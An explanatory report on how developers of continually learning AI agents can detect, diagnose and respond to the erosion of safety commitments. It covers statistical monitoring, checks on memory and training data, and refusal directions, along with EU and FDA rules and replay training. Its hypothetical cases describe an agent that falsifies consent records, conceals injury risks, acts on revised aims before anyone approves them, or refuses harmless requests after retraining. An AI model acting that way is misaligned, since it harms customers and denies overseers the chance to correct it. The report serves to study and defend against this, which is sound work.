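Giving the released and current versions the same requests makes the test more precise, because differences in how likely each request is to be refused largely cancel out. Let b be the number of requests that the released version refused and the current version carries out, and let c be the number that the released version carried out and the current version refuses. With n requests, the refusal rate has fallen by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

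Suppose we test the model on the same 1,000 requests before and after six updates, and it now carries out 18 that it used to refuse and refuses 6 that it used to carry out. Its refusal rate has fallen by 1.2 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 0.49, so the drop is about 2.5 standard errors. If each version had answered a different set of 1,000 requests, the standard error would have been 0.71, and the same drop would have been only 1.7 standard errors.

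Pairing still can't detect a single loss of 0.2 points. Even if an update changes the outcome of only two requests, and both are lost refusals, that isn't strong evidence, because two random changes would both be losses a quarter of the time.

*RADE* (2026) recommends recording how often consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request, such as answering instead of abstaining. This gives the developer a list of transcripts worth reading. But the figure is the same whether a model has lost two refusals or gained two, so it's better to count changes in each direction separately. It's also better to compare each version with the released version as well as with the one before it.

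If the outcome depends only on what the system did, requests on which both versions do the same thing need no grading. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to save human labels. If two versions act differently on 0.5% of requests, their error rates can't differ by more than 0.5 points. When labels were still necessary, the method typically needed 327, whereas labelling requests at random needed 2,906. The guarantee doesn't cover free text that a judge has to assess. It could apply to whether the bike-rental agent changed a consent date, but not to whether its message misled the customer. Creep can also go unnoticed across a series of correct verdicts if each one allows a loss of up to a point, so here too the developer should compare with the released version.

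### Adding up weak evidence

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that developers should monitor deployed models much as factories monitor production. They would score the system's behaviour over time, calculate a statistic from all the scores so far, and raise an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. One of the oldest such statistics, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), dates from the 1950s.

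Let x₀ be the number of harmful requests per 1,000 that the released version carries out, and xₜ the number for version t. The running sum starts at zero and changes after each update to

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x₀ − k).

The allowance k absorbs small random rises, and the developer raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. S falls when versions do better than expected, but never below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline.

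In this invented run, x₀ is 20, k is 4 and h is 15. The true loss is 0.2 points per update, as before, and every version gets a fresh batch of 1,000 requests:

| Update | Harmful requests carried out | Count minus 24 | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 23 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | +6 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | +1 | 9 |
| 6 | 34 | +10 | 19 |

The alarm goes off at update 6, about 30 hours after release. The count falls after three of the first five updates, and no change between consecutive updates is significant at the 5% level.

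The total should add up each version's distance from the baseline, not the losses from one version to the next. Those losses add up to the difference between the first and last versions, as in (98.0 − 97.8) + (97.8 − 97.6) = 98.0 − 97.6, so their sum leaves out the evidence from the tests in between.

With these settings, an unchanged model would cause a false alarm roughly once in 1,000 checks. A developer could get a similar false alarm rate by looking only at the latest count and raising an alarm if it is 36 or more. But if the model's true count rose to 30 and stayed there, this simpler rule would take about six checks on average to raise an alarm, while CUSUM would usually take three or four.

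The baseline has to be accurate, because any error in it enters the sum at every check. If the true count at release is 20 but the developer's estimate is 18, false alarms become about ten times as common. The developer should therefore test the released version on many more than 1,000 requests.

CUSUM has performed poorly in at least one test on language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to detect drift within single conversations, using rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. A simple threshold caught more but gave false alarms in 9 of 24 stable conversations. In ordinary conversations the decline began with the first turn, so the researchers had no clean period to use as a reference. A developer that has kept the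 released version can use it as the reference, but should still work out k and h for its own system.

### Thirty chances of a false alarm

A single check at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If 30 such checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower when all the checks share one baseline measurement, because their errors then tend to go in the same direction, but it is still far above 5%. A developer that updates its system every five hours would run 1,752 checks a year and could expect about 88 false alarms. Its staff would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

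If the developer knows that it will run 30 checks, it can divide the 5% among them. Continual learning has no planned end, but the developer can still give check n a level of 5% / (n(n + 1)), since these levels never add up to more than 5%. Later checks then require a larger loss to set off the alarm, about 3.9 standard errors at the 30th check. The steady loss in the example would typically set off this alarm at around update 15, after about three days.

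Tests based on betting can be more flexible. Imagine a tester who starts with $1 and looks only at requests on which the released and current versions behave differently. Before each one, the tester bets half of the money that the current version is the one that complied. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong one by 0.5. In general, each bet changes the wealth W to

W × (1 + λ(2w − 1)),

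where λ is the share of the money at stake (here 0.5), and w is 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one.

If the current version is no worse than the released one, these bets are either fair or unfavorable to the tester. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the tester can check the total after every request and stop at any time. In the paired example, with 18 lost refusals and 6 new ones, the tester would have 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁶, or about $23, and would raise the alarm.

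ZayxShawn uses this formula in the opposite direction, so that an agent accepts a change only after strong evidence that it helps. The agents accepted almost no useless changes. However, the guarantee covers each proposed change separately, so the risk of at least one wrong decision still grows over a long run. A safety tester can avoid this by carrying the accumulated evidence over from one version to the next, so that a single 5% risk covers the whole series.

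For that guarantee to hold, each check needs fresh requests that both versions answer. If the tester reused old requests, one that a version happened to carry out would probably get the same result from the next version, and the tester could win money by betting on it again. The fresh requests should also come from the same pool. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier corrections for repeated testing fail when the data change over time, as live conversations do.

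The betting test is slow to react if a model first improves and then declines. Twenty wrong bets in a row would leave the tester with about a millionth of a dollar, and the tester would then need 42 correct bets in a row to reach $20, compared with 8 from the start. CUSUM doesn't have this weakness, but it will give a false alarm if the developer runs it for long enough, so it is reasonable to run both.

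Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, extend the betting approach to scores between 0 and 1, such as how toxic an answer is. A small neural network φ learns from earlier batches to tell the two versions' scores apart. For a baseline score s and a current score s′ on the same prompt, the wealth changes by a factor of

(1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)) / e^ε,

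where ε is the amount of change that the developer tolerates. The researchers removed the safety training from Llama-3-8B to different degrees. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test caught even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

This test reacts to any change in the scores, including improvements. In one experiment it flagged a better translation model after about 100 samples, so an alarm alone doesn't show erosion. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger phrase.

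### Noise that the simple formula leaves out

The figure of 0.63 points assumes 1,000 independent requests. Many test sets contain several wordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. *evalci* (2026) reports that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. In the worst case, 100 requests in ten wordings each would give no more information than 100 independent requests. The 6-point loss after 30 updates would then be only about two standard errors.

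Testing the same version twice is a simple way to measure the real noise level. In his test of self-interest, Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings and found an apparently significant difference in 2, about as many as chance would produce. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness rather than the grader, so extra questions would have helped more than a better grader. His harmful-request test had only 35 questions, and the smallest change it could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 points. He also found differences of up to about 3 points when the same model ran on different servers, which is a good reason to run the released and current versions side by side.

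Averaging several answers to each request reduces the noise from a model's randomness. For a set of 164 coding problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison, and 1 to 2 points after averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes another option, which is to use the probabilities that the model gives to its next tokens. For refusals, these could show that "I cannot" has become a less likely opening before the model stops refusing. The same paper advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. A test at temperature 0 may also measure the model at a setting that customers never use.

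Training also adds randomness. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. The model's random choice of words contributed to this range, but the range is about twice as wide as we would expect from five tests of 440 requests if all five models were equally safe.

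Sometimes an unlucky random seed makes a version less safe. If the developer is testing the exact version it will release, that drop in safety is real, not a measurement error, and customers will get the less safe version. Seeds matter more when the developer wants to know whether the training data caused the drop.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose the bike-rental agent never conceals an injury risk in 300 trials. If its true rate of concealment were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates. If 2,000 customers a month asked about the dangerous seat post, a 1% rate would give about 20 of them a false assurance.

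If n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. It follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 clean trials. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

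The company can pool trials from successive versions, but the pooled result is weak evidence about the newest one. If 30 versions each complete 300 trials without a failure, the average failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but the newest version could still have a rate of 1%.

Changes in the rate of rare harms are even harder to establish. Suppose the released version fails in none of 300 trials and the current version fails in three of 300. If both versions had the same failure rate, all three failures would still fall on the current version one time in eight. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. For grave harms, the company shouldn't wait for statistical significance. One confirmed case of the agent concealing an injury risk is enough reason to hold back an update.

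### What frequent testing costs

A company that releases a version every five hours and gives each one 1,000 fresh requests needs about 1.75 million answers a year, or 3.5 million if the released version answers them too. Those 3.5 million answers would cost $35,000 at an assumed 1 cent per graded answer, or $3.5 million if each test is an agent task that costs $1.

Testing 200 requests per update would cost the company a fifth as much. The company would notice slow erosion later, but CUSUM and the betting test combine evidence across updates, so small batches can still reveal it. A large sudden drop would show within one update. The company could then run the full test once a week.

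Fraser's team paid $37.95 each time it fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly, so training with five seeds would cost about $190. That is cheap for a single experiment, but few companies would want to train every update five times.

Outside auditors and business customers often don't know when a provider has changed a model. Cheap checks can help them decide when a full safety test is worth paying for. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a model gives to tokens at different times, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to detect changes with very few queries. Both methods detect harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A developer that knows its model changes every five hours would gain little from using them on that model, but could use them to check that a grader it rents from another company hasn't changed.

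## Explaining a fall in the score and deciding what to do with the update

When an alarm goes off, the developer knows that the agent scored worse than the released version, but not why. Suppose the bike-rental company has made 40 updates. In a test of 200 requests to backdate a consent record, the released agent carries out 4 (2%) and the current one 32 (16%). The company should pause further updates and save a copy of the whole system, because an agent that keeps learning may change again during the investigation. It can then run five checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

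### Checking the test, then the look-alikes

The first check is to rerun both versions on fresh cases, with the same grader that scored the release. If the gap disappears with the old grader, the grader had changed. If it mostly disappears on the fresh cases, chance was probably responsible. Even a real loss will usually look somewhat smaller the second time, because a loss is more likely to trigger an alarm when chance has exaggerated it, so the fresh result is the better estimate. If the gap grows, the agent may have become familiar with the old cases, which would have hidden part of the loss.

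The agent may also have become worse at recognising tests. In that case, it treats customers as it always did, and the test has become more accurate. To find out, the company can compare the two versions on cases adapted from real conversations, which neither version is likely to recognise as tests. If both backdate about 16% of those records, the agent's treatment of customers hasn't changed, but the commitment was weaker at release than the company believed.

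The second check uses the harmless look-alikes. An agent that has become more willing to act on any risky request will refuse fewer look-alikes too. An agent that has become worse at telling the two apart won't necessarily do so. Psychologists separate these possibilities with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of look-alikes refused),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Suppose the agent refuses everything it doesn't carry out, so its refusals of harmful requests have fallen from 98% to 84%, and that it refused 10% of look-alikes at release. Its d′ was then 3.3. If it now refuses 1% of look-alikes, d′ is still 3.3, and only its threshold has moved. If it still refuses 10%, d′ has fallen to 2.3, so it has become worse at distinguishing a falsified record from a genuine correction.

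Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on three ordinary tasks. The same calculation, applied to their averages over all six task orders, shows that d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.6 on Llama and from 1.1 to 1.3 on Mistral, even though the models complied with more harmful requests. The increase in compliance was therefore apparently not due to a lost ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. These estimates are rough because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and different judges scored them.

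A lower threshold still counts as erosion if it lets through more harm than the company meant to allow. But it should be easier to repair, because the company can make the agent stricter if it accepts some needless refusals. If d′ has fallen, changing the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

### Memory, training data and ability

The third check is to remove the agent's memory and test it again. It's best to test all four combinations of old and new weights, with and without the memory. Suppose the rates of harmful compliance are:

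| | No stored memory | Current memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released weights | 2% | 9% |
| Current weights | 3% | 16% |

Removing the memory from the current agent lowers the rate by 13 points, which is nearly the whole increase, but adding the same memory to the released weights raises the rate by only 7 points. The other 6 points come from combining the memory with the updated weights, which make the agent more likely to act on what its notes suggest. If the company deleted the notes and kept the updated weights, the rate would return to nearly 2%, but the agent might react just as badly to its next few hundred notes.

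Deleting the memory also shortens the agent's input and removes practical knowledge. Replacing it with the same amount of text about an unrelated subject, such as bike maintenance, keeps the length constant. If the memory caused the fall, the company can test each half of it to narrow down the cause. If a single note out of 300 is the cause, repeated halving finds it in about nine rounds. If many notes contribute, neither half will reproduce the full fall, and the company may have to remove every note of a certain type.

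Restoring only the part of a system that people usually read can be misleading. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small preliminary experiment in which an agent's self-description changed from careful and aware of uncertainty to decisive, with few caveats. When the experimenter restored the original description but kept the memories the agent had built up under the new one, the agent was still more decisive than it had been at the start. An engineer who read only the self-description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

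The fourth check is to retrain without the suspect batch of data. The company goes back to the version before that batch, substitutes the same number of ordinary examples and repeats the later updates. If the new copy keeps refusing, the batch caused the loss. If it loses about as many refusals as the original did, the cause may be training in general, or settings such as the learning rate. As in the five-arm experiment, the company should repeat this with several random seeds.

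Removing one batch will not prevent the loss if another batch is also enough to cause it. Under reinforcement learning, the later batches also contain answers from an agent that the suspect batch had already changed. Reusing those answers may bring the problem back, so the company has to let the retrained agent produce its own.

The fifth check is whether the agent has become more able rather than more willing. The rate of harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests the agent attempts, multiplied by its success rate on those attempts. An agent that attempts 20% and succeeds at 10% of those has a rate of 2%. If its success rate rises to 80%, the rate of harmful compliance rises to 16% with no change in willingness. If greater ability explains the rise, the agent's success at genuine corrections should have risen by a similar amount, which can be checked using the look-alikes.

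The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives another example, an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot that learns from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons and becomes better at exploiting them. No commitment has weakened, so this isn't erosion, but the company still can't dismiss the alarm, because the change is dangerous.

An agent may also have forgotten what makes an act harmful. The company can show it a proposed change of date and the signed form, and ask whether the change would make the record false. If the agent gets this wrong more often than it used to, the company needs to restore that knowledge as well as train the agent to refuse.

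Together, the checks should give these results:

| Cause | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| The grader changed | The original grader finds no gap |
| Chance | The gap mostly disappears on fresh cases |
| The agent recognises fewer tests | Both versions behave alike on cases adapted from real conversations |
| A lower threshold for risky requests | The agent refuses fewer look-alikes, and d′ stays about the same |
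| Memory | Neutral notes lower harmful compliance, and the agent's notes raise it in the released version |
| A harmful batch | Retraining with ordinary examples in its place prevents most of the loss |
| Training in general | The loss remains after retraining without the batch |
| Greater ability | The agent attempts as many harmful requests as before but completes more of them |

Several of these can be true at once, so finding one cause isn't a reason to skip the remaining checks.

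### Erosion or legitimate correction

A real change in behaviour may be one the company wants. A useful test is whether the people responsible for the commitment would approve the total change from the version tested before release. It isn't enough that managers approved each update along the way, because each manager may have seen only a small difference from the previous version.

Suppose the released agent refused to correct any consent date without a manager's permission, and the updated agent corrects the date itself when a signed form proves the error. Managers who saw both versions handle the same 50 cases would probably approve of this change. They probably wouldn't approve if the updated agent also changed dates when there was no form but the customer sounded sure. The company should ask about the two changes separately, since people might accept the bad change to get the good one.

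The test is harder to apply when the people responsible disagree. Suppose the released agent told the company's safety team about every faulty seat post, including the customer's name and any injury. Some customers complained that they had never agreed to this. Over 40 updates, the agent learned to ask for permission first and to report nothing if the customer refused. The company's privacy officer may see this as a correction, while its safety manager may see it as the loss of a commitment that protects other riders. The decision also affects those riders, but most of them don't know about the fault.

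Here the company needs a new rule, perhaps that the agent always reports the fault but leaves out the name unless the customer agrees. Until someone with authority has decided, the change should count as unapproved. Otherwise, the company would let customer complaints settle a conflict between privacy and safety. This default has a drawback, because the old behaviour did violate some people's privacy.

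The managers' standards may also have changed. After a year of working with the agent, they may approve of its behavior because they have got used to it, or because experience has taught them that the original rule was too strict. Before showing them any results, the company can ask them to write down what they would accept. It can then show them the old and new answers without labels. It can also ask someone who has never worked with the agent to judge the answers. If that person objects and the managers don't, the managers should at least have to explain what they have learned.

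Approval doesn't make a change ethical or legal. A company might approve an agent that understates its fees. The test only separates changes the company would endorse from those it never really chose, so someone independent also needs to judge whether the commitments are good enough.

### When an agent revises its own aims

Most of the causes above involve training data or notes about past work. An agent might also change because it has thought about its aims. Ngo's *Value systematization* defines that process as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's main human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many ordinary moral intuitions with the single value of maximising welfare. People who systematise their values have to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to preserve the values they already have.

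Suppose the bike agent has separate commitments to state fees honestly, report injuries and be polite. After a difficult week, it concludes in a note that all three are ways of sparing customers distress. It will stay polite, but it now has a reason to understate an upsetting fee or hide the fault in the seat post. If it had instead concluded that all three were ways of respecting customers, it might have kept them all and handled new situations better. A reviewer could reasonably have approved either note.

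Ngo likewise expects some systematisation to be helpful. An AI system that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would want under idealised conditions, but one that values emotional connection and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. Ngo thinks such changes are hard to predict or detect.

This is still mostly a hypothesis. When Ngo proposed it, there were no clear examples of AI systems doing the equivalent with high-level beliefs. Ngo also expected early human-level systems to be more conservative about their values than people are. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports that researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals at all. It argues that agents will have reasons to, for example when being helpful conflicts with being honest, or when nobody has said what people would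 want in a new situation. An agent's conclusions disappear at the end of a session if it has no memory, but they can spread to other copies through a shared memory.

If the bike agent has revised its aims, one principle should explain the changes in several commitments, and those changes probably began soon after it wrote a note about its goals. Removing the note should reverse the changes if they haven't reached the weights. A good test is to use the suspected principle to predict behaviour in a new area. For example, an agent that wants to spare customers distress should also start to play down lost deposits and late payments, even if neither came up in its training or notes. The breadth of the changes alone isn't good evidence of revised aims, because training on narrow harmful data can also cause broad misbehaviour.

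The design in *MicroVerse* (2026) would make such changes easier to follow. Each simulated agent has a fixed profile of its original values and moral boundaries, and a second profile that it can edit only while reflecting. The simulation saves the current profile at regular intervals, whether or not the agent has changed it. A company could do the same, but behaviour may not match a written profile, as the experiment with the restored self-description suggests.

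An agent could also disagree with a commitment without eroding it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in which the company hopes that Claude will endorse its core values after reflection and asks to hear about any disagreement. An agent that reports a disagreement but keeps to the commitment has proposed a change, which people can then judge. If the agent acts on its disagreement before they do, the company should treat the result like any other unapproved change.

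### Why a preserved refusal direction can mislead

Testing a model's behaviour is slow, so one alternative is to look inside the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking after every batch of updates whether the mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. It argues that this could take fewer resources than testing huge numbers of prompts, and that a mechanism might visibly weaken before the model's behaviour changes. It also stresses that tools for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns are not yet mature.

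One candidate is the refusal direction. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated the average point for 112 harmful prompts and for 112 harmless ones, at one layer of each model. The refusal direction is the difference,

r = (average for harmful prompts) − (average for harmless prompts).

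In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a direction in the activations that causes the model to refuse requests. When they removed this direction, the models almost stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

To see whether training has changed the direction, researchers can calculate its cosine similarity to the original. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared several training methods, averaged here over three task orders:

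| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: harmful compliance | Llama: cosine | Llama: harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (released model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks, while matching the released model's outputs | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks, with added examples of safe answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |

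A developer who chose between the Mistral versions by their refusal-direction scores would have picked the one that scored 0.976, which complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, over the one that scored 0.718, which complied with almost none. This is partly because the released Mistral was already unsafe, so staying close to it preserved its harmful behaviour as well as its refusals.

The cosine also measures how far the direction has turned, but not whether the turn made the model more or less safe. On Mistral, task training alone turned the direction by about 43 degrees, and the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests. With safe answers added to the training, it turned by about 44 degrees, and the model complied with 1.0%. On Llama, too, the direction turned furthest in the safest version.

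The model may also have started to refuse through a different mechanism. Removing the refusal direction from the released Llama eliminated 69% of its refusals, but after the model was trained with safe answers, removing the trained model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6%. Its refusals may depend on another direction, another layer or several directions together. The researchers couldn't tell which because they tested only one layer with 60 prompts.

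Internal measurements can still give early warning, especially when reasoning hides a change in the model's answers, as it did in Kaplan's experiment. A sudden change in an internal measurement is a good reason to run more behavioural tests. But the results on Mistral show that a developer shouldn't release an update just because the refusal direction looks the same.

### Accept, hold, roll back or retrain

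The company should accept the update if the alarm was false, or if the people responsible approve the whole change and no other commitment has weakened. An approved change needs a new written commitment and new test cases, or the old test will keep raising the alarm.

Holding the update while the checks are under way makes sense provided the version already in use is safe, but after slow erosion it may not be. If each update lowers the score by 0.2 points and the alarm goes off at the sixth, the version in use has already lost 1 point. Holding the sixth update avoids only a sixth of the total loss.

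If the version in use may be doing serious harm, such as concealing an injury risk, the company should roll back without waiting to find the cause. It should return to the most recent version that clearly passes against the fixed baseline, which may be many updates old. Going back further than necessary loses useful improvements, but the company can restore those later.

A rollback has to cover the weights, memory, tools and standing instructions together, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new notes. The company also has to keep the withdrawn version's answers out of future training data. A rollback doesn't correct records the agent has already falsified, of which there would have been 32 if the test had been real. After a failure in actual use, someone has to correct the records and tell the customers.

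Retraining makes sense when the company knows what caused the fall and wants to keep most of what the update taught. The company can leave out the harmful batch or mix in examples of the earlier behaviour (replay). Retraining could weaken a different commitment, so the new version needs the full set of tests before release.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on systems that keep learning, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A customer-service agent like the bike company's would usually fall outside them. The rules also don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

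Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The page doesn't yet include the 2026 amendments to the article, so companies need to check the amended law before relying on the exact wording.

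This rule has a fixed baseline in principle, because the provider has to compare a change with what it planned at the first assessment, but small updates might still escape it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a recruitment tool that a company regularly retrains on the last twelve months of applications. Each retraining looks like maintenance, but may slightly change how well the tool works for different demographic groups. If the company judges each retraining separately, it may never find a substantial modification.

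Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one, though this would create extra work for companies. Such checks would address the problem directly, but they are a think tank proposal, not a legal requirement.

Providers also have some freedom to choose the limits at the first assessment. A provider that describes its future changes broadly will need fewer new assessments. For most of the listed high-risk uses, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment itself. The rule would protect much better against erosion if the technical documentation had to state a maximum total loss for each safety commitment.

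Changes can also cause harm outside the system that changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery. A planned update to the first could make the second less reliable, even though neither has undergone a substantial modification. Testing each system alone would not reveal this problem, so the hospital has to test them together.

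Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. It has no exemption for small updates. The requirement clearly covers a recruitment tool that learns from its own biased shortlists. It is less clear that an agent's growing willingness to follow harmful instructions counts as bias, even when the agent also learns from its own answers.

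### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies another company's model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below this level. Its guidelines aren't legally binding.

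Small updates can easily stay below the threshold. Suppose a company adapts a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. With 10 million tokens per update and an update every five hours, the company would take about 285 years to reach it. With 2 billion tokens per update, it would take about 17 months, but only if regulators added the updates together instead of judging each one separately.

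Compute is also a poor measure of erosion. In the three-task experiment, a single update on 5,000 examples badly weakened Llama's refusals. The compute threshold is meant to identify companies that have substantially changed a model, and it was always unlikely to detect a loss of safety.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer's own updates. The Commission's guidelines treat those updates as part of the same model's life, and developers of the most powerful models have to assess serious risks throughout that life, however small each update is. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a safety and security report that signatories of the EU's code submit before release and update as risks evolve.

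### Medical devices and company policies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical AI device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

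Such a plan prevents bio-creep, the build-up of small losses from one version to the next, only if its tests use a fixed baseline. FDA guidance from 2017 handles this better for changes outside a plan, because manufacturers should compare a changed device with the last version the agency cleared. Small changes can then together require a new application. The baseline still moves whenever the FDA clears a new version, so some bio-creep is still possible.

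AI developers have written their own triggers for new evaluations. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new full assessment when a model had gained substantially in effective compute (a measure that includes better training methods) or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for new evaluations after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents. A time limit is still a sensible way to catch small updates, because it applies however little each update changes the model.

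OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. A series of updates with small gains could more easily fall outside that rule, unless the company measured the total gain from a fixed version.

All three policies focused mainly on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An agent can stop refusing harmful requests without gaining any new ability. A rule based on capability might therefore never require a new assessment, and even a rule based on time could lead to one that tests the agent's abilities but not whether it still refuses harmful requests.

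## Training methods that preserve commitments, and their costs

A developer can protect safety commitments during every update, for example by adding examples of earlier behaviour to the training data, rather than wait for an alarm and then repair a system that customers are already using. This has worked well in short experiments, though it has often increased needless refusals.

### Replay and distillation

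Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two kinds of reminder in their experiment with code, German summaries and science questions. They stored 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. In each update they mixed all 500 with the 5,000 examples for the new task, and trained the model to reduce the loss

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β · CE(f(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α · MSE(f(Xᵣ), Zᵣ).

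The term CE(f(X), Y) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. X is a prompt from the new task, Y is the answer the model should learn, and f(X) is the model's output. CE stands for cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the right answer. The loss is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

The β term is replay. It works in the same way, but on a stored prompt Xᵣ and its stored answer Yᵣ, so it trains the model to refuse a harmful request even if the released model would not have refused it.

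The α term is distillation. Before the first update, the researchers ran the released model on the stored examples and saved Zᵣ, the scores it gave to every possible next token. MSE is the average squared difference between Zᵣ and the current model's scores. Suppose the released model scored "I" at 8 and "Sure" at 3, and the current model scores both at 6. The squared differences are 4 and 9, and training pushes the scores back toward 8 and 3. Distillation therefore preserves how much higher the released model scored one opening than another.

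Setting β to 1 and α to 0 gives replay alone, reversing those values gives distillation alone, and setting both to 1 combines them. The results below are averages over three task orders, after the third update. The over-refusal rates are for the hard harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
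| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (released model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay made Mistral far safer than it was at release, but the model then refused two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts. The increase in refusals looks small on Llama only because Llama already refused most of those prompts. On an easier set, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with replay but was 4.5% with distillation.

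Protection hardly reduced performance on the new tasks. Mistral's average score on code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without it, so a product team that tracked only task scores would miss the extra refusals.

Replay made Mistral better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as stricter. Its d′, which measures this ability separately from the threshold for refusing, rose from about 1.1 at release to 1.9 after replay. If the developer could relax the retrained model until it again refused 13% of the hard harmless prompts, it would carry out roughly 22% of harmful requests, less than half the original rate. Like the earlier d′ estimates, this one is rough, but it suggests that some of the over-refusal is avoidable.

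The choice of stored examples may explain part of it. The harmful ones were plainly worded requests, while the harmless ones imitated the elaborate style of jailbreak prompts. A model could have learned to refuse any plainly worded request that sounds risky, which describes many of the harmless test prompts. Matched pairs like the look-alikes for the bike-rental agent would remove this clue, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test them.

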